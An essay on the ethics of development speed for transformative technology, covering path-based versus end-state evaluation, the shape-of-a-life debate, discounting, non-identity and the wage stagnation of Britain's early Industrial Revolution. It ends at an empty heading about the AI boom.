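# How Fast Should Transformative Technology Be Developed? The Ethics of Judging Whole Development Paths

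## What it means to judge a path and not only its destination

A transformative technology is one that changes living standards, risks or institutions on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Changes of that size take decades. The people who live through the early years may lose their trades or their health, while much of the gain goes to people who come later. Faster development brings the gains forward and might relieve poverty and illness sooner, but it may leave less time to notice dangers. How fast to develop such a technology is therefore partly an ethical question, and much of the disagreement is about whether to evaluate the world at the end or the whole course of events that leads there.

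Philosophers who write about the long-term future call the whole course of events a trajectory, or path. *Trajectory change*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, quotes a definition of the world's trajectory as a rough summary of how the future will unfold, covering wealth, technology, happiness and culture. It suggests picturing the trajectory as a collection of graphs. "Trajectory-based ethics" is a convenient label for a set of questions about such paths. No school of philosophy goes by that name, and the people who work on these questions would otherwise agree on little.

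### Two paths to the same place

Suppose a country has a constant population whose average wellbeing is 100 today. On Path A, the country replaces its old economy all at once. Wellbeing drops to 70 for 20 years, then jumps to 200 and stays there. On Path B, wellbeing climbs evenly from 100 to 200 over 60 years, after which the two paths are identical.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Level from year 60 on | 200 | 200 |
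| Total over 60 years | 9,400 | 9,000 |
| Same total at 3% pure time preference | about 3,610 | about 3,780 |
| Lowest level | 70 | 100 |
| Years below the starting level | 20 | 0 |

State-based appraisal looks at the condition of the world at one time, usually the end, so it has to rate A and B as equal. There is a case for ignoring history in this way, even though it looks like a defect. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick held that the justice of what people own depends on how they came to own it, and he seems committed to a similar view about states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes a case that is awkward for that view. Some aggressors seize a coercive apparatus that took many years of murder and plunder to build, then have a sincere change of heart and use it only to protect people's rights. The legitimacy of their state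 then seems to depend mainly on how it behaves now. Similarly, a citizen of year 100 inherits the same country from Path A as from Path B.

Another way to judge is to add up wellbeing along the path. Path A has 20 years at 70 and 40 years at 200, which makes 1,400 + 8,000 = 9,400. Path B averages 150 for 60 years, which makes 9,000. Path A comes out ahead by 400, equal to four years of life at today's level. The philosopher Toby Ord generalizes this method in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. Let v(t) be the value of humanity's condition at time t, and τ the time at which humanity's future ends. The value of the whole future is then the area under the curve, V = ∫ v(t) dt, taken from now to τ. Here v(t) can include art, knowledge or the badness of inequality as well as happiness. The method assumes that value can be added up and that it is separable across time, meaning that each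 moment contributes the same amount whatever came before or after it. Separability rules out path-sensitive value, so a fall followed by a recovery must be worth exactly as much as the same years in reverse. Ord also acknowledges that the framework does not cover any part of morality unrelated to value, such as personal freedoms or unbreakable rules.

The remaining considerations are features of the path itself. Path A declines for 20 years, while Path B never does. An average of 70 might mean that everyone is somewhat poorer or that a tenth of the country is starving, and someone who cares about the worst point on the path will want to know which. It also matters whether anyone is sacrificed for the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Nozick's objection to judging justice by the figures alone with three possible distributions of income among three people: 12, 10 and 9;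 4, 22 and 13; or 20, 8 and 8. Someone who wants the largest total picks 4, 22 and 13, and an egalitarian picks 12, 10 and 9. But each distribution also has a history. Where the incomes are 4, 22 and 13, the first person is the slave of the second, and the third works as overseer. Where they are 12, 10 and 9, the first person is a slave in all but name for one week a month. Only where they are 20, 8 and 8 is that person free. None of this can be worked out from the incomes. The example concerns incomes at one time, but the point also applies to sums across time, since the total is 9,400 whether or not the people who lived through the years at 70 agreed to them.

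Nozick concluded that nobody may impose losses on some people for the sake of any overall social good. Taken strictly, this means that a lead of 400,000 would not excuse Path A if it violated people's rights. Much depends on what counts as imposing a loss. On Nozick's theory, forcing a hand weaver to work in a mill would be unjust, but customers who ruin the weaver by switching to a cheaper mill do no injustice, because they are only spending their own money as they choose.

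A path can also be judged by whether a society can turn back. In year 10 of Path B the country stands at about 117 and could stop there. In year 10 of Path A it stands at 70, and the figures don't show whether it could return to its old economy. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a reason to care about this, which is that people have repeatedly been wrong about what an ideal society looks like. For that reason it rejects aiming at a fixed utopia. It also criticizes solving urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, because that gives no way to set priorities when many huge problems arrive together. The essay recommends aiming for a good waystation, a society with very low catastrophic risk, many options still open and sound ways of debating what to value. It therefore judges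 a path by an intermediate state, and values that state for the paths that lead on from it. The essay calls its list of desirable conditions provisional, and two of them conflict, because a society that keeps its options open has to be able to change its institutions, but the essay also recommends that good institutions be hard to overturn.

### When the benefits come, and to whom

Pure time preference, usually written ρ, is the yearly rate at which wellbeing counts for less merely because it comes later. At 3% a year, compounded continuously, wellbeing 20 years away counts for about 55% of its full value and wellbeing 60 years away for about 17%. All of Path A's good years come after year 20, so discounting reduces its total more than Path B's, and B moves ahead by about 3,780 to 3,610. The ranking switches at a rate of a little over 1.6%, although the facts about the country are the same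 in both calculations.

Pure time preference (ρ) is easily confused with other reasons for discounting the future. Later people may be richer, so an extra pound would benefit them less, which is why the social discount rate that governments apply to money often includes a term for growth as well as ρ. Future benefits may also never arrive, because something kills the people who would have enjoyed them. Ord sets both reasons aside, since the curve measures value rather than money and risk can be included separately, and then puts ρ at zero. The argument is partly empirical: people may want their own benefits early, but experiments Ord cites suggest that they are roughly indifferent to when other people receive benefits. Since people's preferences don't settle what they ought to prefer, the case also includes moral arguments for treating people equally whenever they live.

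A total over 60 years also lumps different people together. On a person-affecting view, a choice is judged by its effects on people who already exist or who will exist whatever anyone chooses. An impersonal view counts the wellbeing of everyone who might come to exist. The two views can judge the same choice differently because large choices change who is born. *The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that even a small change in the timing of a conception very probably produces a different person, and that a change in a society's technology alters the timing of nearly all conceptions. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

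Within a few generations, Paths A and B contain almost entirely different people. Nobody born in year 50 of Path A can complain of having missed Path B, because they would not exist on Path B. The people with a personal stake in the choice are mostly those alive at the start, and which path is better for them depends on how long they have left to live. Path A's running total overtakes Path B's in about year 38, so someone with 30 years left does better on B, while someone with 50 years left does better on A.

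Each view has a well-known problem. Parfit imagines a community that uses up its natural resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. The people who live in the bad times would not exist without that policy, so if their lives are still worth living, there is nothing wrong with the policy on a strict person-affecting view. The policy is wrong on an impersonal view that adds up everyone's wellbeing. But that view also implies that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose lives are very good, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion.

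### Risk along the way

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of the future's potential value. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example without extinction, a stable global totalitarian regime from which the world never escapes.

Economists and philosophers describe how such a danger changes over time using the hazard rate, which they borrow from engineers who apply it to pumps and microchips. It is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. NIST's *Repairable systems, non-repairable populations and lifetime distribution models*, part of a handbook from the US standards agency, compares it to a speedometer, which shows 45 miles an hour at one instant and perhaps a different speed at the next. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability that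 the catastrophe has happened by the end of the period is 1 − e^(−H). At a hazard rate of 0.5% a year for 60 years, H is 0.3 and the probability is about 26%. It is less than 30% because a catastrophe can strike only a world that has survived so far. Ten years at 3% a year give the same H and the same probability. A short, dangerous passage to a new technology (transition risk) can therefore be as likely to cause a catastrophe as a long stay at a mildly dangerous level (state risk).

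Even a small risk can change which path is better. Suppose the jump in year 20 of Path A carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, and Path B carries no such risk. If we weight each outcome by its probability, Path A still leads by 9,320 to 9,000 over the first 60 years. After that, Path A is worth 198 a year on average and Path B 200, so Path A's lead disappears after another 160 years, and Path B pulls further ahead every year the country lasts beyond that. Those later years determine which path is better on an impersonal view with no time preference, but they hardly count on a person-affecting view, since everyone alive at the start would normally be dead by year 220.

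The least realistic part of this is the assumption that Path B is safe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a paper on AI that far surpasses human ability, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that the real choice is between "different risky trajectories". People also die for lack of a technology, from diseases it might have cured and other dangers it might have reduced.

### Speed, direction and deployment

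People can change how fast they move along a path, or where it leads. Ord distinguishes two changes of speed. With an advancement, humanity reaches every later point sooner by the same amount, such as a year. With a speed-up, humanity achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. Neither alters the sequence of conditions a society passes through, but a change of direction does. One way to change direction is to advance some kinds of progress relative to others, which Ord calls differential progress in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought humanity endangers itself because its technology improves faster than its wisdom. If he was right, speeding up both equally might not help, but speeding up wisdom alone would. Many arguments that seem to be about speed are really about differential progress, because people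 who want to slow one technology often want something else, such as a defence against it, to arrive first.

A laboratory can develop a system without deploying it, so a government that wants more time for safety work can ask for slower development or later release. Under many combinations of assumptions, Bostrom favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

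Most technologies have given society some time between discovery and widespread use, but that interval can shrink. According to an essay on anticipatory ethics from the Knight First Amendment Institute, PageRank, the doctoral research behind Google's search engine, took around five years to reach hundreds of millions of people. By 2010, a research result on predicting which links people would click could reach 700 million Facebook users within months. AI models can now reach billions of people through a software update. The essay concedes that this is contentious, because other researchers expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, as earlier technologies did. But if the interval is short, waiting to see what harm a technology does before responding is a much worse policy than it used to be.

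Judging a path in advance means forecasting it, and the record of such forecasts is poor. The same essay recalls confident predictions that the internet would trap everyone in echo chambers, and warns against predicting a technology's effects from its design without considering the society that will use it. It argues that ethicists should give up on predicting how everything will turn out, and should instead consider plausible extensions of present systems and look for particular hazards that someone could still design away. As an example, it cites researchers who showed early on that machine-learning systems could discriminate against minorities, and credits them with keeping the actual harm smaller than many had feared. Drawing a curve like Path A's 60 years ahead would require much more foresight than this.

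Each of the ten cases that follow isolates something that is usually mixed up with other things. They are not a representative sample, so counting how many favour caution would prove nothing. A philosophical puzzle holds the total fixed and varies only the order. Industrialisation and biotechnology provide episodes in which real people were harmed by speed or by delay, and climate policy provides a dispute that depends heavily on the discount rate. The formal models have exact assumptions, so a reader can change one and see how that affects the answer. The AI proposals concern a decision that is still open, and some come from people who want to go faster, others from people who want to slow down.

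## Two histories with the same total: does the order of good and bad matter?

Path A and Path B have different totals, so someone can prefer one without caring about the order of events. To isolate order, philosophers compare two lives with the same total. *It's Not the Slope that Matters*, a paper on wellbeing, uses Benjamin Button, the F. Scott Fitzgerald character who is born old and ages backwards. Forwards Button ages like everyone else, and gets 2 units of wellbeing in infancy, 5 in childhood, 10 as a young adult, 15 in middle age and 20 in old age. Backwards Button gets the same amounts in the opposite order. Both lives total 52 units, but many people think the life that improves is better because it improves. Dale Dorsey (2015) calls this the shape of a life hypothesis and considers it plausible in its own right.

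If the five stages are instead five generations of equal size, the same figures describe two civilisations, one rising from 2 to 20 and the other falling from 20 to 2. People who defend a painful period of development usually point out that life got better afterwards. They might mean that the later gains were larger than the earlier losses, which is a claim about totals, or that hardship followed by prosperity is a better history than the reverse, even when the amounts are the same.

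### Velleman's case against adding up

The best-known argument that order matters is in David Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* (1991). Velleman describes one life that goes from a deprived childhood to a peaceful retirement and another that goes from a blissful childhood to misery in old age, with the same total of good and bad moments. He thinks most people would call the first life better. He claims only that this judgement is reasonable, but if wellbeing simply added up, it would be ruled out from the start. He also thinks addition misdescribes how we read biographies, because nobody finishes the chapters on a happy childhood and concludes that the subject has already accumulated 15 years of wellbeing. A defender of addition can reply that the 15 happy years did happen, whatever came later.

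Velleman is concerned less with whether a life improves or declines than with how its events bear on one another. The philosopher Michael Slote had suggested that goods count for more when they come late in life, but Velleman doubts it. He thinks a politician offered ten years of success, in either their thirties or their fifties, would probably be indifferent. The politician would start to care on learning that the later success would complete a slow rise and the earlier one would come just before a collapse. In Velleman's strongest examples, two lives have the same well-being at every moment, and so the same total, but their events are connected differently. In one, a politician toils for years and then either wins an election or wins the lottery and retires early. The election victory makes the toil worthwhile, while the lottery win makes it superfluous. In another, ten bad years of marriage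 lead either to happiness with the same spouse or to a divorce and an equally happy second marriage. The bad years are just as bad in both lives, but in the second they are wasted.

Learning from misfortune is a similar case. If a life's value were a sum, a bereaved person urged to learn from the tragedy could sensibly answer that they would rather read a book, since any lesson of equal value would offset the loss equally well. Velleman thinks this answer misses the point of the advice. A lesson drawn from the misfortune doesn't change how much it hurt, but it redeems the misfortune, whereas the book would only compensate for it. He concludes that no formula could calculate the value of a life from amounts of momentary wellbeing, even if it accounted for when each amount occurred. This is a much bolder claim than the shape of a life hypothesis.

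### Pleasure, bias or achievement

Fred Feldman, who defends a version of hedonism, has a reply that *It's Not the Slope that Matters* presents as a dilemma. If the two Buttons notice which way their lives are going, they take pleasure or displeasure in it, and that feeling belongs in the total. If they don't notice, it is hard to see how the direction could have made their lives better or worse. The first half is a fair warning about the thought experiment, because a reader asked to imagine equal totals may unintentionally credit the improving life with extra satisfaction. The second half will persuade only people who already believe that nothing can be bad for you unless you feel it. The usual counterexample to that belief is someone whose spouse successfully deceives them for 30 years.

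The paper's explanation is that people judge a life from the point of view of someone partway through it. At any moment, Backwards Button wants to switch to the rising path because it would give him more wellbeing from then on. People also like to have bad things behind them, and they discount past suffering because they can't change it. If a genie offered to turn your last five years of misery into five years of happiness, it would be strange to refuse just to keep your life's upward slope.

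I think most readers will find the genie example hard to resist, and it leaves little of the case that slope matters in itself. But a bias about time can't explain a preference between the two marriages, because those lives have the same levels of well-being in the past and the same levels in the future. To argue against the importance of stories in general, the paper imagines a narrator who has forgotten which Button the story is about. Listeners who hear that he had fulfilling relationships and mostly succeeded at what he tried could still say with some confidence that his life was good. Velleman could accept this and claim only that they don't yet know everything relevant.

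Perhaps the two lives never contained equal amounts of good, because the election winner achieved something and the lottery winner did not. It is then hard to say when the extra good occurs. Dorsey and some others place part of it in the earlier years. Guy Fletcher, in *All's Well That Ends Well?*, quotes Dorsey's example of the Heisman Trophy, an American college football award, which on this view was worth less to O. J. Simpson even at the time because of his later downfall. Velleman finds such backward effects hard to believe. We don't say that someone's childhood in poverty was better than it seemed because their hopes came true at 40. Even so, achievement explains the election and the marriage with fewer assumptions than Velleman's theory needs. On this account, order matters because effort has to come before the success it produces, but improvement over time adds no value in itself.

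### How people rate whole lives

*End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (Diener, Wirtz and Oishi, 2001) reports three studies in which people rated complete lives. According to LitCharts' guide to *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, one character was Jen, who is extremely happy until she dies instantly and painlessly in a car crash. Some participants read that she died at 30 and others at 60, and in some versions she lived five years longer. Participants paid little attention to how long a life lasted. They rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly above the same life with some mildly pleasant years added, which the researchers named the James Dean effect after the film star who died at 24. They also rated a terrible life as more desirable when some moderately bad years were added at the end. Extra years in the middle of a life made less difference.

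Rozin and Stellar (2009), in *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, varied what happened after a person's death. They asked 68 students to rate 18 short life stories from 0 to 100. In one, Alex discovers a drug at 35 and the world praises him until he dies at 75. A second version adds that, after his death, the drug proves to cause birth defects and does more harm than good. In another story, José spends 40 years in prison as a traitor and dies there. The longer version adds that his country later honours him as a hero.

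| Life | Rating | Story stops at death | Story continues after death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex, drug discoverer | Goodness | 86.0 | 57.9 |
| | Happiness | 84.8 | 71.7 |
| José, political prisoner | Goodness | 24.6 | 46.1 |
| | Happiness | 30.0 | 38.8 |

The change in the goodness ratings may be sensible. Alex wanted to cure people and ended up harming them, and anyone who values achievement should think less of his life as a result. The change in the happiness ratings can't be right, because nothing discovered after Alex's death could have made him less happy at 50. Rozin and Stellar suggest that a general impression of the story spills over into the rating, or that readers project their own knowledge onto the character. The shifts in happiness were about half as large as the shifts in goodness, so a fair amount of the shift in goodness could be spillover too. The students do not seem to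 have confused a good life with an engaging story. When 38 others rated how engaging the stories were, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with the goodness of the lives.

Research on shorter experiences has found similar preferences. *Affective integration in climate change communication* recounts an experiment in which people who had put a hand in painfully cold water preferred a longer spell to a shorter one if the longer one ended less painfully. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled the studies and found that the most intense moment and the last one have a large effect on how people evaluate an experience, larger than that of its trend. A life that improves over time also ends well, so the preference for Forwards Button might be due entirely to the ending.

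Fletcher turns that possibility into a theory of value, on which wellbeing at the end of a life counts for more than wellbeing at other times. He thinks a dog's owner has at least some reason to prefer a vet who vaccinates painfully and puts dogs down painlessly to one who does the reverse. But if endings get extra weight, adding a pleasant stage can make a life worse. If the last stage counts double, Forwards Button's life is worth 72 and Backwards Button's 54. If Forwards Button then lives through one more stage, a mildly pleasant one worth 4, his old peak loses its double weight and his life drops to 60, so he would have done better to die sooner. A smaller multiplier reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The experiments show that many people do judge lives like this, but it's hard to believe that a few pleasant years could really make a happy person's life worse.

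### What goes wrong without separability

Ord's sum assumes separability, which means that if two possible histories are identical for some stretch, such as their first century, what happened in that stretch makes no difference to which history is better. If this holds for every set of periods, and some technical conditions are met, the value of a history can be written as a sum, V = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ, with one term for each period. The sum may still give different dates different weights, as it does under pure time preference. If every date has equal weight, reordering the periods doesn't change V, so the two Buttons have equal value.

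Without separability, people need to know about the past to choose between futures. Two countries could be in the same condition today and face the same options, yet one ought to choose differently because it had a golden age 3,000 years ago. Derek Parfit raised this objection to judging outcomes by average wellbeing, which is also not separable. He thought that research in Egyptology could not be relevant to whether we should have children.

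A life can slope upward because it ends better or because it starts worse, and Fletcher doubts that anyone has a reason to arrange a worse start. He imagines parents who move from Nice Town to Underwhelming Town so that their child's life will improve later. He also imagines a researcher telling a successful person with amnesia the "good news" that their forgotten youth was horrible. Joshua Glasgow, who believes that gains are good in themselves and losses bad, replies that the harm of the extra pain might always exceed the benefit of the slope.

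Suppose a life is worth its sum, plus half of every gain and minus half of every loss. Gains and losses along the way cancel, so the adjustment is half the difference between the last level and the first. Forwards Button's life is then worth 52 + 9 = 61 and Backwards Button's 52 − 9 = 43. Lowering Forwards Button's infancy from 2 to 1 reduces the sum by 1 and raises the bonus by only 0.5, so the life gets worse overall and Glasgow's reply works. But if the life is divided into days, one wretched first day lowers the starting level as far as a wretched infancy would, and so adds the same bonus while reducing the sum by a tiny fraction as much. To prevent that, the bonus has to be worth less than a single day, and then it can hardly explain why Forwards Button's life seems so much better. Glasgow could average the starting level over several years, but would need a reason for choosing that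 number of years.

This problem is less serious for Velleman. In his examples, redemption removes a blot from a life, which gives nobody a reason to add the blot. But his theory rules out the kind of sum Ord uses for humanity's trajectory, and he offers no calculation to replace it.

### A history that nobody lives through

When a hard youth is followed by a good middle age, the person who suffered is also the one compensated. In the rising civilisation, the first generation gets 2 and the fifth gets 20, but each generation's own life might be flat. Nobody experiences the whole climb, whereas even the dog in Fletcher's example is there for both the vaccination and the end. Velleman argues that a cow, which can't care about long stretches of its life, has good and bad moments but no further interest in how they are arranged. A civilisation seems to have even less claim to such an interest,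 because it has no wellbeing of its own.

One could still say that a history of progress is better, even though it is not better for anyone. This view is consistent, but it sometimes implies that we should make an early generation worse off to improve the pattern of the whole history, which would be hard to justify to that generation.

Achievement carries over to generations more easily, because people's projects outlive them. José, for example, won recognition as a political thinker only after he died. If a generation drains marshes or founds schools for its grandchildren, its effort succeeds in a rising history but is wasted in a declining one. The order of events therefore matters to particular people because of what they were trying to do.

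In *Idea for a Universal History* (1784), Immanuel Kant found it puzzling that earlier generations seem to toil only for the sake of later ones, and that only the last generation will live in the building its ancestors worked on without intending to. He thought this was nevertheless necessary if a species of rational but mortal beings is to develop its capacities fully. That may explain why progress takes many generations, but it does little for the builders, who had no such plan and so can't count the finished building as their success. John Rawls later raised the same concern when he asked how much each generation should save.

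A less mysterious reason to prefer the rising civilisation is that we find it hard to believe history stops after five generations. A sixth generation would inherit a world at 20 if the civilisation had been rising and at 2 if it had been declining. If this explains the preference, it is largely about the future and is compatible with judging each history by its total.

William MacAskill makes this concern with what comes next explicit in his Forethought essay "Viatopia", where he defines it as an intermediate state "on track for a near-best future, whatever that might look like." People can aim for such a state without knowing what the best future is, just as a teenager with no career in mind can see the point of an education. MacAskill and Ord had earlier proposed a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from calamity and debates what a good life is. MacAskill now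 treats that as one possible viatopia.

Whether a society is on track does not depend only on whether it is rising. A society at level 15 that has stopped growing but knows how to avoid war could be better placed than one at level 20 that is still rising because it is using up its soil. Velleman remarks that almost any childhood could begin a good life, but that by middle age only a few continuations would complete it well. Viatopia is in effect an attempt to keep a civilisation from narrowing its good options too early.

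It also softens Kant's puzzle a little. MacAskill lists material abundance and the ability to avoid war among the things a society needs whatever future it ends up wanting, and people living at the waystation would enjoy both themselves. But the earlier generations who have to bring society there might not, and the essay gives no rule for how much anyone may ask of them.

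## The early Industrial Revolution: can later gains justify earlier harms?

Britain's industrialization between about 1780 and 1850 is the usual example of development that harmed early generations and made later ones better off. Cotton mills, steam engines and railways started a rise in income per person that has continued since, but many of the people who worked the machines and lived in the new towns gained little from it, though historians still disagree about how little.

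### How far wages fell behind

Output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described it in *The Condition of the Working Class in England in 1844*. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%, so wages recovered more than half of what they had lost relative to output per worker.

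| Period | Output per worker, growth per year | Real wage, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late 18th century to about half by the middle of the 19th, while capital's share rose from 20% to over 40%. Allen explains this with a model in which new technology raises the demand for capital, and so the rate of profit. Capital and labour were poor substitutes at the time. Allen puts their elasticity of substitution at about 0.2 for 1810, compared with zero if production needs the two in fixed proportions and one in a common textbook model. Better technology therefore did little for wages until there were enough mills, houses and machines to go with it. Household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing,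 so the money for this investment came from profits and rents. By about 1850 enough capital had accumulated, and from then on wages rose with productivity.

Allen fitted the model only to the income shares of 1770 and 1860, yet it also reproduces the timing of the changes in between, which supports it. Another possible explanation for the hardship is bad luck and bad policy. Harvests failed, the Napoleonic Wars made food expensive, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept it expensive until 1846. Allen suspects that these were incidental, since the model works without them. But that doesn't prove the Corn Laws did no harm, and any hardship they caused was not necessary for progress.

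Historians dispute the wage figures. Allen relies on Charles Feinstein's *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998), which adjusted manual workers' earnings for unemployment, the number of their dependants and the costs of town life, and found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. *The Standard of Living Debate and the British Industrial Revolution* (2016), a survey of the controversy, reports that Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson had earlier found that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Gregory Clark goes further and argues that manual workers' incomes grew much faster than output per head, which would mean that workers gained more than the rest of the population.

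Much of this dispute is about prices, because a historian who thinks the cost of living fell further will find a higher real wage. Allen's working paper *Pessimism Preserved* built a new price index from the best components of Feinstein's and Clark's, and the result was much closer to Feinstein's. Allen is a party to the dispute, so his result can't be treated as neutral. Clark's evidence also calls for caution because Clark (2005), in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*, followed the wages of building workers, and no machine replaced bricklayers in the way that the power loom replaced hand weavers. Even Lindert and Williamson, who are optimists, found a long stagnation before 1820. On their figures, a worker born in 1780 was about 40 before wages began to rise quickly.

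### Children, health and the slower alternative

Wages leave out much of what shocked contemporaries, including child labour. The historian Jane Humphries studied more than 600 autobiographies by working-class men and found that boys in the early industrial generations typically started work at about ten. The Factory Act of 1833 barred most textile mills from employing children under nine. In 1851, the census still recorded jobs for over a third of boys aged 10 to 14. Children had worked on farms and at cottage spinning wheels long before the factories, so historians disagree about how much of this child labour was new.

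Life expectancy in England rose from about 36 years in the 1780s to about 40 in the 1820s, then hardly changed for half a century. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimate that in the large provincial towns it fell from about 35 in the 1820s to about 29 in the 1830s. Evidence on height, which reflects childhood food and disease, is harder to interpret. Roderick Floud and colleagues found that military recruits born in the second quarter of the 19th century were shorter than those born a little earlier. Critics reply that the army attracted men with few other prospects, so when civilian jobs improved, the average recruit may have become shorter even if the population did not.

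Whether slower industrialisation would have spared these people depends on how they would have lived otherwise, and Britain would not have stayed as it was in 1780. England's population roughly doubled in the first half of the 19th century. Allen calculates that from 1800 to 1830 the growing number of workers per acre reduced output per worker by 0.19% a year, while extra capital added only 0.13% and productivity growth added 0.69%. Without the productivity growth, output per worker would have fallen slightly. The historian T. S. Ashton made the same argument in 1948 by pointing to Ireland, which had a similar rise in population and little industry, and lost about a fifth of its people in the 1840s to starvation, disease and emigration. Ireland also had potato blight and a British government that did too little about it, which weakens the comparison.

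Deaths in the towns are the best evidence on the other side. Allen, following Williamson, notes that Britain skimped on housing and infrastructure as its towns grew. Slower growth would have given builders more time to provide drains and clean water, but higher spending would also have helped. Allen's figures count against the idea that the hardship was unavoidable. Allen calls the surge in inequality intrinsic to growth because profits paid for investment, but also estimates that capitalists saved only about a fifth of their profits. With capital's share at 40%, they were consuming about 32% of national income. Moving 5 points of that to workers, who received about 50%, would have raised workers' incomes by a tenth without reducing investment. The money for better wages or drains existed, though the state might have been unable to collect it in tax, and owners might have responded by saving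 less.

### What the gainers could have paid

If we add up wages across generations, later gains quickly outweigh the pause. Suppose that real wages had kept pace with output per worker from 1780 to 1840. On Allen's figures, and assuming smooth growth, each place in the workforce would have earned an extra 9.4 years' pay at the 1780 rate. Delaying the later rise in wages by seven to eight years would have cost about the same by 1900. If we value each gain relative to the worker's income, because an extra shilling matters more to a poorer worker, the break-even delay rises to about 11 years. But a delay would have affected more workers, since the workforce more than doubled between 1840 and 1900, and its cost grows if we continue the sum past 1900. Without a discount rate, which the next section discusses, the gains over a long enough future could outweigh almost any hardship in a single generation.

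A weaver who went hungry in 1820 might reasonably ask what good later economic gains did them. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939 that a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay. This test works only if the losers are still alive when the winners gain, as they were in Kaldor's example, the repeal of the Corn Laws. Someone aged 20 in 1800 could expect to live into their late fifties, so they would die at about the time that wages began their long rise on Allen's figures. A clerk who benefited in 1890 could not have compensated them, because they were already dead.

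A government can partly solve this problem by borrowing to compensate the losers now and having later taxpayers repay the debt out of future growth, although the food and clothing still have to come from people alive at the time. Parliament knew how to do this. In 1833 it voted £20 million, about 40% of a year's government spending, to compensate slave owners for emancipation, and gave the enslaved people nothing. Shortly afterwards it rejected a proposal for minimum rates of pay for hand-loom weavers.

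Supporters of compensating people like the weavers argue that a country which welcomes a new technology for the common good shouldn't leave the losses to those who happen to work in the trades it displaces. Defenders of free markets reply that nobody has a right to keep their customers, and that a duty to compensate everyone who loses out could stop useful change. The second objection concerns full compensation and has little force against poor relief, retraining or a minimum income, none of which requires anyone to prove which machine put them out of work.

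John Rawls asked what rate of saving people would agree to if they didn't know which generation they belonged to. Seven Pillars Institute's *Just Savings Principle* explains that they would avoid a high rate for the early stages of development, because they might turn out to live in the poor society that had to bear it. They would still want everyone to save something, since every generation except perhaps the first benefits from what its predecessors saved. According to Picchio, Rawls later suggested that the correct principle is the one any generation would have wanted preceding generations to follow.

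Britain might pass this test on how much it saved. Investment rose from about 6% of national income in 1760 to about 11% in the 1830s and 1840s, which is low by modern standards. Britain does much worse on who bore the burden. Rawls also held that inequalities within a society are just only if they benefit its worst-off members, and it is hard to see how the mill owners' consumption did that.

Rawls quoted the Russian writer Alexander Herzen's remark that human development is a kind of "chronological unfairness", because later people profit from their predecessors' labour without bearing the same hardships. Rawls thought this feeling was natural but misplaced. He argued that nobody can do anything for the dead, and that a fact nobody can change can't be unjust, though the way institutions respond to it can be. This is a good answer to a weaver who resents having been born before antibiotics,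 but it doesn't answer one who resents being hungry in 1830, when plenty of richer people were alive to help.

Some of the harm cannot be excused by any later benefit if people have a right not to be used for others' gain. Parishes sent orphans and pauper children, some of them from London, to northern mills and bound them there as apprentices until adulthood. Many early water-powered mills stood in thinly populated valleys and depended on such children. By the 1820s most of Lancashire's raw cotton came from American plantations. The number of enslaved people in the United States grew from about 0.9 million in 1800 to 3.2 million in 1850, and no British wage series includes them. A child who died of typhus in a Manchester cellar is a different case, because nobody's plan depended on that death. Respecting the right not to be used would have ruled out the apprentices' indentures and slave-grown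 cotton, and so slowed the cotton industry's growth, but the right does not limit the pace of invention itself.

### Whom a slower Britain would have spared

Most of these arguments assume that the same people would have lived whatever the pace of development. The non-identity problem, which Parfit illustrated with railways and motor cars, undermines that assumption. If Britain had industrialised more slowly, the well-paid workers of 1900 would never have existed, so fast industrialisation did not make them better off than they would otherwise have been. On a strict person-affecting view, their wages do not count as a benefit to weigh against the weavers' losses.

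The same reasoning poses just as much of a problem for critics of industrialisation. A child working in a mill in 1835 would almost certainly not have been born if Britain had taken a slower path from 1780. Different children would have been born and had easier childhoods. A strict person-affecting view therefore implies that a decision in 1780 to industrialise quickly would have wronged hardly anyone born long afterwards, as long as their lives were worth living.

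Parfit didn't accept conclusions of this kind. In *Energy policy and the further future* (1983), he argued that it is bad if the people who live are worse off than other people who could have lived in their place, even though the choice is worse for nobody. In *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles* (2017), he proposed a Wide Dual Principle, which counts both the total benefit to everyone and the amount each person receives, and gives large benefits to individuals more weight than slight ones spread over an enormous population. Under either principle, the prosperity of 1900 can count in favour of rapid growth, but it doesn't compensate the people who worked in 1800.

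The non-identity problem matters much less when we judge how people who already existed were treated. An overseer who kept a nine-year-old at work for 13 hours harmed that particular child, who would have been better off with a shorter day. The Factory Acts helped particular children whom inspectors could identify. The moral case for such laws is therefore stronger than the case for having slowed the whole economy.

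### Is the AI boom another Engels' pause?

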